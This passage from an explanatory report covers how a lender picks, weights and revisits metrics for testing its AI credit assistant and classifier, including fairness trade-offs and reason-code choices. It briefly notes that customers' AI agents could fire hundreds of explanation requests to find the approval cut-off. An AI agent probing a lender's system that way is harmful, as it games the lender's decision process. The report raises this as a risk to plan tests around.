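The evidence for the last entry comes from an experiment in *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), in which 8,860 UK adults judged hypothetical credit decisions. In one case, the algorithm had wrongly refused someone because it ignored relevant information. Of the people who saw only a list of the available data, 51% challenged the refusal. Of those who also saw which data mattered and the exact decision rule, only 31% did, although this group felt more confident about challenging errors. The lender therefore can't assume that a fuller explanation will help applicants spot mistakes, or rely on applicants' own ratings to find out whether it does.

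Unequal effort and unnoticed mistakes could each count as a separate harm. Adding them to the list would lower plain coverage from 11 of 12 to 11 of 14, or 79%, even though the metrics would be the same. A lender can raise its coverage by keeping its list short, so readers need to see the list to interpret a coverage figure.

### Events that reopen the choice

When the supplier updates the language model or the lender retrains the classifier, the lender repeats the existing tests. It reconsiders the metrics themselves if:

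- the assistant gains the power to change something, such as a payment date,
- actual defaults exceed 1.25 times the predicted number for two months in a row,
- a kind of request that the tests don't include makes up more than 1% of a month's conversations,
- customers' own AI agents start talking to the assistant,
- a harm occurs that isn't on the list,
- the relevant law changes,
- 12 months pass.

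The lender's tests assume a human applicant, but a customer's AI agent could request 500 explanations in an hour to work out where the cut-off lies. Customers' agents are already a practical concern. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reports that banks have detected them inside customers' accounts.

### What another competent team could decide differently

Some steps leave little room for disagreement. A toxicity benchmark can't show that the system leaked a polite applicant's debts, and 60 tests can't support a claim that needs 300.

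The weights are more open to dispute. A team that thought its likelihood ratings were guesswork could weight by severity alone. The full set would still be far better, covering 91% of the total against 33% for the ad hoc set. But the leak test would add as much coverage as the gap in wrong refusals, so a team with a small budget might choose different metrics. Even specialists differ on judgments like these. When three members of Mehrotra's team independently classified the same research papers on trustworthiness, their average agreement was 0.62 out of a possible 1.

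Another team could compare the share of refusals that are correct in each group instead of the share of repayers refused, since the lender generally can't equalise both. Coots and colleagues describe a further conflict, in which a model that included race and gender would price loans more accurately for each group, but the law requires lenders to ignore both. A team that wanted equal prices for equal risk would see the lost accuracy as a fault in the lender's classifier, but a team committed to ignoring group membership might accept it.

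Two teams could disagree about the main reason a lender refused an applicant, because official US guidance gives two example methods for finding it. The lender can choose the factor on which the applicant falls furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
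|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 62 |
| Debts | 30 | 48 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, this applicant is 18 points behind on debts and 15 on payment history, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 points on debts and 22 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. More advanced methods also depend on the comparison group. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) divides an applicant's shortfall exactly among the factors, but notes that an exact division doesn't show that the lender picked the right people for comparison. The lender should choose the comparison group before it tests the assistant. Otherwise, its staff could switch groups until enough explanations counted as correct.
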